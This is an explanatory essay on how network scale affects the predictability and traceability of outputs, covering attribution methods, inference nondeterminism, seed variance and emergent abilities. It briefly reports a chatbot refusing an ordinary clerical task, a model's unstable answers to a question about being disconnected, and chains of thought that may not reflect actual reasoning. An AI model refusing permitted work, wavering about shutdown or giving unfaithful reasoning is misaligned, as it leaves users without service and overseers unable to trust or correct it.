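# How Scale Affects the Predictability and Traceability of Neural Network Outputs

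## What does it mean to predict or trace a network's output?

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small arithmetic steps. It takes in numbers that describe an input, such as a loan application, a scan or a passage of text, and multiplies and adds them in stages to produce other numbers. Software turns those into a credit score, a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. The multipliers are set by a training procedure that adjusts them over many examples, not chosen by hand.

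The outputs of such a function are often hard to predict or trace, even though every step is ordinary arithmetic and anyone with the network's files can inspect all of it. Predictability is how well people can anticipate an output, or some property of it such as its correctness, before running the network. Traceability is how well they can attribute an output to whatever produced it, after the fact. Researchers want to know how both change with scale, which includes the size of the network and the amount of data it was trained on.

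### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a lender who scores applicants on two inputs, yearly income and existing debt, both in units of £10,000. Between the inputs and the output sit two hidden units:

- first unit = max(0, income − debt)
- second unit = max(0, 2 × debt − income)
- score = 2 × first unit − second unit

Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the products, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The lender approves any score above zero.

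An applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2 sets the first unit to 3 − 2 = 1 and the second to 4 − 3 = 1. The score is 2 − 1 = 1, and the lender approves. The two intermediate values, called activations, change with every applicant, while the six weights (1, −1, −1, 2, 2 and −1) are fixed once training ends. A network's parameters are its weights plus added constants called biases, which this network lacks. Units side by side form a layer. The number of units in a layer is its width, and the number of layers a signal passes through in sequence is the network's depth. This network has a depth of two, counting the output.

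If income stays at 3 and debt rises from 0 to 4 in steps of 1, the score goes from 6 to 4, 1, −3 and −5. Each step lowers the score by a different amount, first 2 points, then 3, then 4, then 2 again, because the network's units switch on and off. The second unit stays at zero until debt passes 1.5, and the first falls to zero once debt reaches 3. With only two units, there are few enough cases to list them all.

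A training run finds such weights by starting from random values and adjusting them repeatedly. Each time, it puts past loans through the network and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A number called the seed determines the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so runs with different seeds end with different weights.

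Large language models learn from text in the same way. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open Llama 3 models, a token covers just under four characters of English on average. The model predicts each next token, and the loss is higher when it gave the correct token less probability. This stage is called pre-training. Post-training then tunes the model to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Most of these models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks with two main parts each. Attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward layer then transforms each position separately. The feed-forward layer works much like the lender's network, but has 53,248 hidden units in the largest Llama 3 model. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and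 colleagues, 2025) defines a transformer's width as the length of the activation vector that passes from block to block, and its depth as the number of blocks.

### 810 billion operations per token

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a transformer performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the same count for the weights and adds a term for attention, which grows with the length of the text. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses practically all of them for every token. One token therefore takes about 810 billion operations, excluding attention. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need more than 25,000 years to complete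 them.

A complete and correct record of a network's calculation doesn't explain why the network produced a particular output, because that explanation requires a comparison with what other inputs would have produced. This is true even of the lender's network. Its record lists six multiplications, three additions and two checks against zero, but it doesn't show that a debt of 3 would have led to a refusal. To learn that, someone has to change the debt and run the network again. It's easy to guess which change is worth trying when the record has eleven entries, but nobody can read a record with 810 billion.

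The entries also lack names. A lender knows what income and debt mean, but activation number 5,000 in layer 60 of a language model has no agreed meaning. Bereska and Gavves (2024) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that a single neuron (one unit of a layer) often responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. One account of why is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by spreading each feature over a combination of neurons that overlaps with the combinations for other features. If this is right, an explanation has to be in terms of directions in the activations, and researchers have to find those directions first.

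### Four things to predict

The first thing one might predict is a network's average performance over many inputs, such as its loss on unseen text or the share of test questions it gets right. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that average performance improves very predictably with scale, but specific abilities and outputs do not. The claim about averages is based on fitted curves called scaling laws. The paper compares average performance to seasonal averages, and specific abilities and outputs to daily weather.

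Average performance is of little use, though, to a passenger about to set off in a self-driving car. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. Success can be predicted quite well for car A from how winding the road is, and for car B from fog alone. Two more cars require both variables. For the last two, E and F, any pattern would take a much more complicated rule to describe, if there is one. The owner of car A can therefore stay at home when failure is likely, while the owner of car F has only the average to go on. Predicting whether a system will answer a particular question correctly is thus a separate task from predicting its average accuracy, and two systems with identical accuracy can differ completely in how predictable their individual answers are.

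The same weights can also give different answers to the same question. A language model's output is a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary, and software usually draws the next token at random from that list. Even without the random draw, results can vary, because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects how it rounds them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes software that makes calculations match bit for bit.

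Finally, one may want to know what a network would answer if it were retrained with the same design and data but a new seed. Researchers study this by training several copies, each with its own seed. A Stanford group trained five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium this way, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses these models. Ganguli and colleagues cite work on programs that learn to play Atari games, where results varied strongly when only the seed changed.

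A model could have some of these properties without the others. A credit model could be right about 90% of applicants and return the same score every time one of them applies, yet refuse her after the next retraining, with no change in average accuracy.

### Four places to trace an output to

Being able to predict an output doesn't guarantee being able to trace it, or the reverse. For example, an engineer may work out why a delivery robot failed to arrive even though nobody could have predicted the failure. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats predicting such failures as more important than explaining them afterward.

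In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) divide tracing into three problems, which assign scores to parts of the input, internal components or training examples. They point out that the same few techniques work for all three: changing something and measuring the effect on the output, computing how fast the output responds to a tiny change (the gradient), or fitting a simple linear function that approximates the network.

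The lender's network is small enough to try some of this, starting with the input. Setting the debt to zero raises the score from 1 to 6, which gives debt a contribution of −5. Alternatively, the score near this applicant equals 3 × income − 4 × debt, so multiplying the debt of 2 by its gradient of −4 gives a contribution of −8. Both calculations are correct. Zhang and colleagues describe eight popular input-attribution methods as versions of one procedure, in which a simple function approximates the network around the input. The methods differ in the region they approximate and in how they measure the fit, so they can disagree about the same output.

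An output can also be traced to the network's internal components. Ablating the second hidden unit, which means forcing it to zero, raises the score from 1 to 2, so that unit contributed −1. This result would interest the engineer more than the applicant.

An output can also be traced further back, to the training examples. The network penalises debt because of the loans it trained on, and the direct way to test any one loan's influence is to delete it, retrain the network, and compare the outputs. This requires a full retraining for every example. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, but they rely on assumptions that large networks don't satisfy exactly.

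For language models, a fourth candidate is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It is the only one of the four in plain language, but it is itself an output of the network. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that language models can mimic human-like explanations without giving the actual ones, so researchers have to check separately whether the written steps affected the answer.

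A separate question is which of these would satisfy a legal duty to explain a refusal. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of her debt still doesn't know why the network weighs debt so heavily, and she couldn't learn what to change from a list of influential past loans.

### Depth, width and data rarely move one at a time

Kaplan and colleagues approximate a transformer's parameter count as 12 × layers × width². For the largest Llama 3, with 126 layers and a width of 16,384, this gives 406 billion, almost exactly the published figure. The close match is partly luck, since Llama 3's layers differ in detail from the ones they assumed. Models with the same parameter count can have many different shapes, since halving the width and quadrupling the number of layers leaves the formula's total unchanged.

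Developers make little use of this freedom. The table gives published shapes for some open models, ranging in size from the 7-billion-parameter version of *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, to DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 32 | 4,096 | 7 billion | 5.93 trillion |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion |
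| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 70 billion | about 15 trillion |
| Llama 3 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 7,168 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 33 trillion |

Depth and width rise together in Llama 3, so if a behaviour changes between the 8B and the 405B model, the comparison can't show which of the two is responsible. The models were trained on nearly the same number of tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter for the small model and about 39 for the large one, so data per parameter differs as well. Meta also used the 405B model to improve the smaller ones during post-training, so the three models aren't independent. Depth and width often rise together in families built for research too. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) tabulates one in which depth increases from 3 to 30 layers and width from 96 to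 1,504. When McLeish and colleagues plotted earlier research models and industry models by width and depth, most fell along a single line.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro departs from that pattern, which shows how little we can infer from a parameter count. It has about four times as many parameters as the largest Llama 3, but fewer and narrower layers. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks, so it uses only 49 billion parameters for each token.

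A few studies do separate the dimensions. Kaplan and colleagues held the parameter count fixed and found that shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a similar experiment with about 20 million parameters and a fixed token budget. Increasing the depth from 1 layer to 20 cut the test loss from 1.317 to 1.076, but increasing it to 48 brought no further gain. McLeish and colleagues trained 22 models with 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072, and found that deeper models reached lower loss for the same number of operations, though they took longer to train. These results are compatible if depth matters a lot in very shallow models and only slightly in deeper ones, but McLeish and colleagues call the earlier literature "somewhat inconclusive".

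*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) fits separate terms for width, depth and data to existing measurements. Those measurements come from a family of models with a fairly constant ratio of width to depth, so the split between the depth and width terms probably depends a good deal on the formula the fit assumes.

The largest Gemstones model has 2 billion parameters, 1/800 as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and these experiments mainly measured loss, which is an average. They are therefore weak evidence about how depth alone affects how predictable a single answer is, or how much work it takes to trace one.

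Even the descriptive facts are missing for the most capable commercial models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture, parameter count and training compute, and according to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), the documentation of later models is scattered across system cards, launch posts and model pages. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) credits only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer with disclosing the size of their training data. When Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's chips could produce, it based its calculation on an open model, Kimi K2.6, and cautioned that little is known about how closed models differ.

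## Does the same model, or a retrained copy, give the same answer?

Suppose a lender screens applications with a large language model, and the same person applies twice in one day. Even if her details and the model's weights stay the same, she can get two different answers. Retraining the model between the two applications could also change the answer. Researchers usually study repeat runs and retraining separately, and scale affects them differently.

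### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the software picks each next token. The model gives every possible token a score s, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. If the top two tokens have scores of 2 and 1 and the others are negligible, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives 88% and 12%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

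Temperature zero should therefore make a model's output repeatable, but hosted models often vary at that setting too. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces this partly to rounding, which depends on the order in which numbers are added. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

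Thinking Machines Lab argued that a model can give the same text slightly different token scores mainly because the load on the server varies. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. A common explanation had been that chips do many additions in parallel, which finish in a different order each time, but the lab argued that a typical pass through a language model has almost no steps where that order matters. The differences in scores rarely matter unless two tokens are almost tied. If the order of those two flips, the model continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer can change. The applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server when she applied.

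Software that adds in the same order for every batch size solves this, but it runs more slowly. Morph's web page *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs without such software and a 100% match with it, at an overhead of about 34%. Morph sells code-editing models, but the size of the problem it reports is plausible. The cause is in the serving software, not the weights, so small models have the problem too. Longer answers probably vary more, because they contain more near-ties.

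Commercial chatbots can also fail for more mundane reasons. *Beyond accuracy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them in May and June 2026 on a clerical task, listing eight details, such as question type and difficulty, for each of the 60 questions in a medical exam. Each chatbot got three runs through the ordinary web interface. Gemini 3.5 Flash got all eight details right for every question in the one run it completed, but refused the task in the other two. Kimi K2.6 was also perfect in two runs, but its platform cut off the third. GPT-5.5 completed all three runs but got all eight details right for only about 26% of the questions, mainly because it kept shortening one of the details. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a user who tried each product once could easily have picked the wrong one, and that trying again would help with Gemini's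 failures much more than with GPT-5.5's.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference with a quantity they call error-incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between runs. It relies on a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how widely the model's answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it lies between 0 and 1.

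Each answer to a multiple-choice question can be written as a vector. With four options, A is (1, 0, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its vector and the right answer's vector. If A is right, choosing B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2.

- A model that chooses B every time has an average answer of (0, 1, 0, 0). Its squared bias is 2, its variance is 0, and its error-incoherence is 0.
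- A model that alternates evenly between A and B has an average answer of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Its mean error is 1. The squared bias is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the variance is also 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

More generally, if the model chooses B in a fraction p of its runs and A in the rest, its error is 2p, its variance is 2p(1 − p), and its error-incoherence is 1 − p. A model that is wrong 90% of the time scores 0.1, and one that is wrong 10% of the time scores 0.9. A high score isn't necessarily bad, because on a question like this one, error-incoherence rises whenever a model improves without becoming perfect. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Their main results use a version based on logarithms instead of squares, but they found the same patterns with both.

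The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (500 real software problems, graded by unit tests), and questions about safety-related attitudes. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompt included one of ten sets of example questions, and the model answered three times with each set. Some of the inconsistency measured on those two tests therefore comes from changes in the prompt, so the results don't show exactly how much the answers to an identical prompt would vary.

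On a safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite options on almost every attempt. This question was among the most variable in the set, so it isn't typical.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning a model wrote before its answer. Hägele and colleagues found this for every model when they sorted questions by average reasoning length. This could just mean that hard questions take longer and also produce more scattered answers, so they also split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer half was much more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. On SWE-bench, they found the same difference between runs with more actions and runs with fewer.

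More reasoning does not necessarily make a model erratic. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets the model think for longer on every question, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may be a sign that a run has gone wrong rather than the cause, but the experiments don't settle this.

The size experiments compared Qwen3 models on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them, as a measure of difficulty. The models vary in total parameter count, so the comparison can't separate the effects of depth and width. Larger models were more accurate in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models behaved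 similarly on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

Some of the rise in incoherence on hard questions is probably a result of improving accuracy. Accuracy improved fastest on these questions, and the arithmetic above implies that a model becomes more incoherent as it goes from always wrong to sometimes right. The fall in incoherence on easy questions may be due to errors in the answer key, which Hägele and colleagues assume is never wrong. Any question with a faulty key counts as a consistent error, and such questions make up a growing share of the errors as a model learns to answer the rest correctly.

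In a more controlled experiment, they also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, and depth and width grew together. Larger models ended up closer to the minimum, but the bias shrank much faster than the variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent. This experiment used temperature zero and varied the starting point, so it measures how evenly a model performs across different starts, not whether it gives the same answer each time from the same start.

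Someone who has seen a model make a consistent error can expect it again. Inconsistent errors are harder to anticipate, but averaging several answers reduces them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance, the inconsistent part of the error, fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias, the consistent part, did not change. A lender could similarly average repeated credit assessments of the same applicant. Averaging is much harder when the model takes actions such as sending payments, because each repetition would send more money.

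### Do errors compound faster in bigger models?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, July 2026), a single-author paper, makes the much stronger claim that bigger language models are less reliable. It studies errors within one long answer, where each sentence depends on the ones before it. Chakrabarti had models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families write long factual answers, checked the individual claims, and estimated how the share of unsupported claims changed from the start of an answer to its end. The main result is that scale reduces the error rate at the start by up to 7 times, while the "degradation" over the course of the answer grows by up to 39 times.

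But degradation here means an increase relative to the starting rate, which is lower in larger models. The table gives Chakrabarti's estimates for Qwen3 on the LongFact++ benchmark. The last two columns convert them into percentage points and a final error rate.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Rise in points | Unsupported at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 9 | 72% |
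| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 19 | 57% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 23 | 49% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20 | 42% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15 | 34% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17 | 28% |

The rise in percentage points is largest at 4 billion parameters and shows no steady trend after that. At the end of its answers, the largest model still makes fewer unsupported claims than the next size down, and fewer than half as many as the smallest model makes at the start. The 39-fold figure comes from another benchmark, FActScore, and compares the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion one. At the start, 90% of the smaller model's claims were already unsupported, so its error rate could rise by at most about 11% in relative terms. The larger model started at 14%, so its rate could rise by much more.

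Chakrabarti has better evidence for a narrower claim, that errors cluster more in larger models. In Qwen3 models, a claim was more likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, 1.08 times as likely at 0.6 billion parameters and 1.71 times at 8 billion. The error rate after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29% between those sizes, which implies that the rate after an unsupported claim fell from about 80% to 50%. The gap between the two rates therefore widened from about 6 points to about 21, so an early mistake is a more useful warning about the rest of the answer in a large model than in a small one. Some of the clustering could come from the topic, since a model that knows little about a subject will make errors throughout. Chakrabarti tried to limit this by separately analyzing only the answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims.

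The paper also splits a model's disagreement with a stronger model into bias and variance. Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, both shrank in absolute terms, but variance's share of the disagreement grew from 31% to 49%. This looks similar to Hägele and colleagues' result, but the variance here is across the possible next tokens at a single position rather than across repeated runs.

### One flipped bit

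Retraining adds another kind of randomness, because each training run ends with different weights. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested which sources of randomness in training matter most. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and varied one source at a time, with 100 runs for each. The sources included the starting weights, the order of the examples, the random changes made to the pictures, and rounding differences in the chip's software. Every source had nearly the same effect. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of the test pictures when only their starting weights differed, and on 10.5% when only rounding differed.

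Summers and Dinneen then changed only the last binary digit of one randomly chosen starting weight and kept everything else identical. This is the smallest change a computer can make to a weight, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs, the two networks' accuracy differed by more than 10 percentage points after three passes through the data, but by the end of training it was 90.0% and 90.1%. Over 100 such runs, pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of the pictures, about as much as if every random choice had been different.

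This happens because training is unstable. Each update depends on the current weights, so a tiny difference in the weights makes the next update slightly different, and the difference keeps growing. The source of the first difference hardly matters. The instability requires at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen flipped a bit in a linear model, which has no hidden layers, no test predictions changed. The instability was already present with one hidden layer, so it isn't limited to deep networks.

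The next table shows how often two trained copies disagreed in some of their other experiments.

| Network and task | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Disagreement, all random choices varied | Disagreement, one bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| 14 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.18 | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 18 layers, ImageNet photographs | 0.10 | 20.7% | 20.6% |
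| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.05 | 0.56% | 0.30% |
| Small language model, news text | – | 17.4% | 17.7% |

Larger networks agreed more on CIFAR-10, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the networks also differed in accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy barely changed between runs, but two copies gave different answers for a fifth of the photographs.

### The same accuracy with different answers

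Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, examined this on a much larger scale by training a 9-layer CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, but the networks disagreed on some pictures. For example, 36% of the networks classified one picture correctly, and 61% classified another correctly. Whether a network got one of these right had almost no bearing on whether it got the other right, and the same was true of nearly all pairs of pictures.

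This keeps the total steady, because across 10,000 pictures a network that is unlucky on some will be lucky on about as many others. To check whether the best seeds were really better, Jordan split the test set in half and picked the top quarter of networks on one half. On the other half, they did only 0.02 points better than average. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of just 0.033 points. A developer who retrains many times and keeps the best result is therefore mostly selecting for luck on that particular test.

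Jordan cites an earlier finding that two separately trained networks disagree about as often as a single network is wrong. He also derived a formula for yes-or-no tasks, in which the variance in test accuracy between random seeds equals the error rate divided by twice the number of test cases. If credit models followed the same rules, retraining one that misjudged 10% of 10,000 applicants would shift its accuracy by only around 0.2 percentage points but change the decision for about 1,000 of them.

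This is a form of underspecification. Many equally accurate networks are consistent with the same training data and test score, and the seed determines which one the developer gets. An explanation of one network's output can therefore be correct but incomplete. It may trace an applicant's rejection to her debt and to the components that process it, but omit that a network trained with another seed would have approved her.

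The differences grow when the inputs stop resembling the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet photographs and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The reason is unknown. If the same happens in lending, two models that perform alike in tests on last year's applicants could perform differently in a recession.

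### Width, depth and model size

Older evidence suggests that the seed matters less in wider networks. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) trained networks with one hidden layer of varying width on images, using ten seeds for each of ten random samples of the training data to separate the variance due to the seed from the variance due to the data. Once the networks were large enough to fit their training data, the variance due to the seed fell steadily as they got wider, while the variance due to the data levelled off. So two copies of a wide network with different seeds give more similar outputs than two copies of a narrow one, but extra width doesn't reduce the changes caused by retraining on a new sample of customers.

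Neal also increased depth with width fixed, and total variance rose. In plain networks it rose roughly in proportion to depth, but deep plain networks were hard to train, which makes the comparison less clear. When the starting weights were chosen to keep signals from fading or exploding across layers, variance rose slowly, and going from 25 layers to 200 added only about 0.1 points of test error. These measurements don't separate the effect of the seed from that of the data. At most, they show that extra depth doesn't make networks steadier the way extra width does.

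Neither study used transformers, and all of these networks are tiny compared with current language models. Jordan's experiment with BERT, an early language model from Google, is closer to how firms work today because it starts from a pre-trained model and repeats only the fine-tuning. He fine-tuned BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The larger model was far less stable, with an estimated standard deviation in true accuracy between runs of 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller one. BERT-Large is both deeper and wider, so the comparison can't show whether depth or width caused the instability, or whether size caused it at all. Jordan notes earlier work suggesting that a gentler training schedule largely removes it.

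Training several networks and averaging their outputs also makes answers more consistent. When Summers and Dinneen did this with their 14-layer classifier, disagreement between two separately trained systems fell from 10.7% of the pictures with single networks to 4.1% with averages of five. Averages of twenty still disagreed on 2.0%, and tracing one of their answers would mean examining twenty networks.

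## Can a larger model's performance be forecast from smaller ones?

Developers can rarely afford to train a very large model more than once, so they train small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to the size they are planning. This method predicts a model's average loss well, but it is much less reliable for performance on a particular task, such as adding two numbers or answering exam questions.

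### The scaling law for loss

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the curve:

L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e

L is the loss on unseen text, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The first fraction is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the second is the extra loss from having too little data. Both shrink towards zero as the model and its data grow. The constant e remains, because no model can correctly predict every next word of a text.

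To fit the curve, developers train models with several combinations of N and D, measure each one's loss, and choose the values of a, b, α, β and e that best match the measurements. Before training another model, they can enter its N and D to predict its loss. If α were 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters would cut the first fraction by about 19%, and multiplying them by a thousand would cut it by about 87%.

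Depth and width appear in this formula only through N, which fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape hardly affects loss. Many forecasts simplify further and use only training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. This is roughly 6 × N × D, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3 model. A forecast based on compute alone can't separate the effect of more parameters from that of more data.

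Loss curves of this kind have held over a more than ten-million-fold range of scale, but progress on a single task can still be abrupt. Ganguli and colleagues explain that this is because any one task is a tiny fraction of what a model predicts. If one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 5 to 0, its average loss falls by only 0.00005, too little to notice on the curve.

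Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the original report on GPT-3, describes a similar jump between the two largest versions across ten arithmetic tests.

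### Are the jumps real?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph, performance stays close to chance up to some scale and then rises well above chance.

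One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

Wei and colleagues didn't claim that each ability appears at a fixed scale. DeepMind's Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do well on MMLU, the general knowledge test, while DeepMind's Chinchilla needed only 70 billion. The two models used about the same training compute because Chinchilla trained on more data. In most other model families, compute and parameters rose together, so the graphs can't show which mattered.

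Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Sums usually earn credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. The table gives this probability for a 20-token answer.

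| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

As models grow, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 1% chance of answering each question correctly has about a one-in-three chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, so it can appear to lack the ability.

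Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with size. With all-or-nothing scoring and many more questions, every model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 language tests, appeared under just two scores, both all-or-nothing.

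"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment that deliberately produced a jump in measured ability. Small networks were trained to compress and rebuild pictures, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the measure counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

I find this convincing as an account of many jumps, though it doesn't make them less real to the user.

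An answer with 19 of 20 tokens correct is useless to someone who needs a correct total. By this argument, developers can better forecast accuracy on whole answers by extending the smooth curve for accuracy per token, then raising the result to the power of 20. Small errors in the per-token forecast still grow in the last step. If a developer forecasts 95% per token and the true figure is 97%, the forecast for the whole answer is 36%, while the actual accuracy is 54%.

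Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have some emergent abilities, and some jumps do remain when performance is scored differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists four tasks where this happens, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence, which divides the total improvement by the median improvement from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total improvement is 85 points and the median is 10. The result is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the score jumps 70 points at the last step.

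*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) provides more direct evidence by replacing accuracy on two sets of exam questions with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. Even these measures began to improve only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value. This suggests a real threshold that depends on loss rather than model size, and a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more data.

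### Filling in the curve with public models

Some jumps in performance may appear only because too few models were tested. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump. Ruan and colleagues therefore used about 100 public models from many developers. These models aren't directly comparable by compute, because some model families perform much better than others with the same compute.

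To get around this, Ruan and colleagues compared the models by their scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. They analyzed 77 models from 21 families using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. A single combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the value of the main combination rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

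They then predicted accuracy on a harder task from the three numbers:

accuracy = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers, and the fit determines the weights w and the constant c. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 0, climbs, and levels off near 1.

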